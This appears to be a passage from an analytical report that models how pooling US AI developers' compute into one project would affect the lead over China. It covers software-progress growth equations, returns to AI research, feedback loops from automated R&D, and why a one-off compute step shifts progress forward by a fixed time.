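Hadshar and Davidson think the American lead could even shrink if China responded to an American merger by merging its own developers faster and more efficiently than the US did.

A country gains more from pooling its companies' chips when they are spread more widely among those companies. OpenAI had 29 percent of the five leading American developers' compute at the end of 2025, so pooling would have given it a 3.5-fold step. If the largest Chinese developer had 20 percent of a Chinese pool, a merger there would give it a fivefold step. After both mergers, the ratio of the largest American run to the largest Chinese run would be 30 percent lower than before (own arithmetic; the Chinese share is only an illustration).

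A delay between the two mergers would still give the first country a temporary advantage. If China's merger came a year after the American one, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be 3.5 times higher for that year, and the American project could train at least one model. An estimate that treats the 3.5-fold gain as permanent assumes that China does nothing in response.

China might also lack the compute to compete. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge this possibility and say an American merger would lengthen the lead in that case. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the two to three years from April 2026, because export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy and China's own chip production is behind. Beyond that, the outcome depends on how many chips Chinese companies can smuggle in or rent abroad, and on how quickly Chinese factories improve.

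## When a one-off step could speed up later progress

A single very large training run raises capability once. Whether later progress also speeds up depends on how the project uses its other chips and its new model. It could use the chips to run more research experiments, which would lead to better software sooner. It could also use the new model to do research.

### A growth model with research compute

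Final training runs account for a small part of developers' spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, machine-written training data and models the companies never release. If a merged project kept these proportions, its research compute would grow by the same factor as its largest training run.

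Whitfill and colleagues built a growth model that can be used to work out the effect. It begins with the time horizon, Y, which depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the software. F can be any smooth function. If growth means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm, the growth rates of A and C add up, and the elasticity of 0.454 converts them into growth of the time horizon:

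growth of Y = 0.454 × (growth of C + growth of A)

The next equation describes where better software comes from. E is research compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which software improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

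growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments raise the growth rate, and better existing software lowers it, because researchers have already made the easier improvements. For software to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of this fraction have to grow equally fast. That requires λ × (growth of E) to equal β × (growth of A), so in the long run:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training compute and research compute grow at the same rate, putting this into the equation for Y gives the model's main result:

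growth of Y = 0.454 × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The horizon therefore grows in proportion to compute, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the horizon. Using OpenAI's spending plans, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that a slowdown in spending would delay models from reaching a one-month horizon until 2033 instead of 2029. Under the same equation, a single jump in research compute would not speed up progress permanently. Progress stays faster only if research compute keeps growing faster.

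### Software catches up to a higher level

Suppose research compute rises tenfold overnight and then grows at its old rate. Software starts to improve much faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder, so the growth rate falls back. It returns to normal once A^β has risen by the same factor as E^λ. With λ/β at 0.95, the figure Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, software ends up 10^0.95, or 8.9, times as efficient as it would have been.

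The table shows our own calculations of this adjustment, assuming that β is 1, that only compute drives research, and that the horizon would otherwise double every seven months. The last column gives the project's total lead in months of progress, including the gain from a tenfold larger training run.

| Time after the step | Software efficiency, relative to baseline | Pace of software progress, relative to baseline | Lead in months |
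|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1x | 8.9x | 10.6 |
| 3 months | 3.2x | 2.8x | 15.8 |
| 6 months | 4.7x | 1.9x | 17.7 |
| 12 months | 6.7x | 1.3x | 19.3 |
| 24 months | 8.3x | 1.1x | 20.3 |
| Eventually | 8.9x | 1x | 20.6 |

Whitfill and colleagues say the half-life of the adjustment is "on the order of months" because compute is growing quickly. Under the assumptions in the table, it is six and a half months (own calculation).

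The early rows are too optimistic. No laboratory could make software progress nine times as fast on the day it received new chips, because researchers have to design experiments, wait for the results and build on them. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their equations leave out these delays. The project's first large training run would also use the software available when the run began, so the extra gain would appear only in later models.

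### Ten, seventeen or twenty months

How much software responds depends on how much of the research effort is compute and how much is people. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues combine the two by giving each a weight, and the weights add up to one. If compute has a weight of w, a tenfold rise in research compute improves software by a factor of 10^(0.95 × w), and the whole step is worth:

months = 7 × log2(10) × 0.454 × (1 + 0.95 × w)

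| Weight of compute in research | Software eventually improves by | Horizon multiplied by | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (software does not respond) | 1x | 2.8x | 10.6 |
| 0.33 | 2.1x | 3.9x | 13.9 |
| 0.67 | 4.3x | 5.5x | 17.3 |
| 1 (only compute matters) | 8.9x | 7.7x | 20.6 |

These figures are this report's own calculations from the published constants. The appendix gives labour a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, which makes the step worth about 14 months. The two weights seem to have been swapped by mistake. The 0.67 comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where it is the weight of compute. They base it on compute's share of research spending, which they guess is between 0.59 and 0.75. The returns of 0.95 also follow only if compute has the larger weight, since giving 0.67 to labour would make them 1.10 (own calculation).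 With 0.67 for compute, the better figure is about 17 months.

The last row is simple to interpret. A seven-month doubling time implies that compute grows about 3.8-fold a year in this model, so it takes 20.6 months to grow tenfold (own arithmetic). If all software progress came from research compute, and research compute also rose tenfold, months of total progress would equal months of compute growth. The common figure of 18 months, which assumes 4.5-fold growth a year, would then need no correction for software.

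A real merger would probably fall short of this, because pooling the five leading developers gives a project only 3.5 times the leader's compute. If the leader spends a tenth of its research and development compute on its largest run, the project could make that run ten times larger and still have 2.8 times as much compute as the leader for other research. The step would then be worth 13 to 15 months, depending on whether the weight of compute is 0.67 or 1. If the project instead halved its experiments to make room for the run, and only compute mattered, the gain would eventually fall to seven and a half months. A merger also brings more researchers, but tripling their number would add only about a month and a half (own arithmetic, with labour weighted at 0.33).

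All of these results depend on the elasticity, λ and β staying constant. They also depend on software gains being the same for training runs of any size, although some algorithms help more in larger runs. At METR's more recent doubling time of 89 days, the 10.6 and 20.6 months shrink to 4.4 and 8.6 months (own arithmetic).

### When AI does the research

In the model above, labour is assumed never to limit research, which rules out a feedback loop. Once AI systems can do researchers' work, better software produces more or better researchers, who then improve the software further. A project with a tenfold larger training run would enter this loop with a stronger model, and its pooled chips would let it run more copies of that model.

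Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. At that rate, OpenAI could run enough copies to do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes models as good as human experts that cost no more to run than current ones.

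Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to software research, usually written r. If doubling the total research effort doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. In the growth model, r equals λ/β.

The threshold is 1. Suppose AI does all the research and software efficiency doubles, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. When r is above 1, the larger workforce produces the next doubling in less time than the last one took. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, because ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues write this as:

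dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant. Across three fields of AI, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. At those values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Below the threshold, the loop still increases the gain from a one-off step. If r is 0.5, a tenfold increase in effective compute leads to software that is 3.2 times as efficient. That improvement leads to a further gain of 1.8 times, then 1.3 times, and so on. Together, these gains make software ten times as efficient, so the original tenfold step becomes a hundredfold one (own arithmetic, assuming that research labour is proportional to effective compute). But the baseline firm would benefit from the same loop, so the time gained would not grow in proportion.

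### Evidence on the returns

Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing software progress with the number of published papers, which they used as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Only the 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. Paper counts are a rough measure, because ideas move between fields and much of the work at AI companies is never published.

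Their other method used data on OpenAI's compute and staff from 2022 to 2025 and gave the 0.95 already mentioned. They assumed that software efficiency rises threefold a year. If it rises tenfold instead, the rate that Anson Ho of Epoch AI now considers most likely, the same calculation gives 2.0 (own arithmetic).

These estimates describe what happens when all research inputs grow, but in a software-only feedback loop the number of chips stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill explain that if labour has a weight of only one third, the relevant returns are a third of the estimates. All the central values then fall below the threshold of 1. Even the estimate of 2.0 falls to about 0.67, although the top of the interval for language models stays slightly above the threshold (own arithmetic).

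Whether a one-off step speeds up later progress then depends on how well AI labour can replace experiments. In the weighted model, more researchers always help, but less and less. If compute and labour are strong complements, extra researchers soon achieve nothing because they have no chips to test their ideas. If they are good substitutes, researchers can make up for missing chips by choosing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this relationship with two versions of their model and found strong substitutes in one and strong complements in the other. As Chan and colleagues summarise the result, a software-driven explosion looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, though nobody knows whether they do.

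Some promising ideas have failed at scale, which suggests that experiments do have to grow, but AI researchers might get better at predicting large runs from small ones. Ho thinks that limited compute will probably prevent an explosion, and puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in a year at about 15 percent. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a more optimistic forecast of speed. In its simulations, which hold compute constant, AI progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast.

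Pooling chips would relax this limit once, by letting the project run more experiments for its AI researchers than a single firm could.

### How much research AI did in 2026

AI's share of the work has risen quickly. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, agents working without help finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of attempts to write the code that serves models to users.

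Speeding up individual research tasks does not speed up research as a whole by the same amount. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. Coding agents also need chips. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures use by the company's researchers at the prices that outside customers pay. If use kept doubling every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year (own arithmetic), so growth will soon have to slow or take chips from other work. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected a leading company in 2027 to use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments.

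METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is the best evidence on the overall pace. On the feedback loop, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

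This acceleration is hard to explain if compute alone drives progress, unless Anthropic's research compute grew much faster than its training compute. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. When METR included models from other developers, its estimate fell from about 1.9 times the old pace to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

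Cotra estimates that research labour would have to speed up about tenfold to double the overall pace of AI progress. Software is only one source of progress, so software progress would have to speed up by perhaps two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The rest of the increase comes from ideas becoming harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra's figure rests on assumed weights and the staff's is a personal impression, so neither measures how strongly compute limits research.

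How much a merged project could speed up later progress depends on how much a better model speeds up research, which public scores allow us to estimate crudely. Anthropic's pace of progress about doubled while its models gained roughly 20 to 27 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the better models caused all of that speed-up, the nine points that a tenfold increase in compute may add would make progress 26 to 37 percent faster (own arithmetic).

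### Why the lead in time stays the same

A faster pace will not increase the project's lead in months if the pace depends only on the current level of capability.

Let x be the level and f(x) the rate of progress at that level. The function f can rise as steeply as one likes, so it can describe AI research that speeds itself up. The time needed to go from level a to a higher level b is the sum of many small gains, each divided by the rate at which it is made:

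time from a to b = ∫ dx / f(x), taken from a to b

This formula doesn't depend on the calendar date, so a project takes as long to get from a to b as the leading firm would take later.

Suppose the step lifts the project from level a to level b today, while the firm, starting at a, takes time T to reach b. From b onward, both move through each level at the same rate, so the project reaches every later level exactly T earlier than the firm, however much progress speeds up.

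Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year today, and each point gained adds half a point to that yearly rate. The project raises the index by nine points in one step. The table shows the results, calculated for this report.

| Years after the step | Firm's gain in points | Project's gain in points | Gap in points | Project's lead | Months that a new nine-point step would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
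| 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 6.7 months | 6.7 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 6.7 months | 4.3 |
| 2 | 48.1 | 72.6 | 24.5 | 6.7 months | 2.7 |

The project is further along the curve than the firm, so it improves faster at every date. The gap in capability almost triples in two years, while the lead in time stays at 6.7 months. That lead therefore becomes more valuable to a government that cares about having a much more capable model than a rival on a given day.

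The last column shows the cost of waiting, since the same step saves less time once ordinary progress is faster.

Even when growth is explosive, a one-off jump moves all later progress forward by the same amount of time. In the model Chan and colleagues use, the growth rate of software efficiency depends only on its current level, and with their numbers efficiency would become infinite after 19 months. A tenfold jump in efficiency at the start would bring that date, and the rest of the curve, forward by 11 months. The same jump a year later would bring it forward by only four months (own arithmetic). No real system can become infinitely efficient, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect physical and practical limits to slow such growth long before then.

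### When the lead does change

The result fails when the pace of progress depends on the date as well as the level. The supply of chips depends on factories, power stations and contracts, which are not ready 6.7 months sooner just because a model is better. The project therefore reaches each level with fewer chips than the firm would have had on reaching it later, so its progress from that level is slower.

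In the extreme case, progress speeds up only because more chips arrive each year. The project and the firm then gain the same number of points each year, so the gap between them stays at nine points but the lead in time shrinks. If the pace rises from 14 to 24 points a year, the lead falls from 7.7 months to 4.5 (own arithmetic). The actual outcome is probably between this case and the table above, so the gap would widen and the lead would shorten somewhat.

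Two projects can have the same score for capability but differ in compute and software. A project that reaches a given capability through a larger training run has more chips and older software than a firm that reaches it through ordinary progress. It has yet to make the easier software improvements that the firm has already made, so it could then progress faster, at least until it has made them.

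The argument also requires the firm to reach the project's level eventually. If investment collapsed and ordinary progress stopped just short of the point where AI research sustains itself, a one-off step could carry the project past that point when the firm would never have reached it. The time gained would then have no upper limit. This is the strongest sense in which a one-off step could change the rate of progress, but it requires progress to stall within one tenfold jump of that point.

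Finally, a project might use its lead to stop a rival from advancing. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. If the project disabled a rival's data centres or cut off its chips, the rival would stall while the project kept advancing, and the lead would grow by a month every month. That extra lead would come from the interference, even if the tenfold step had made the interference possible.
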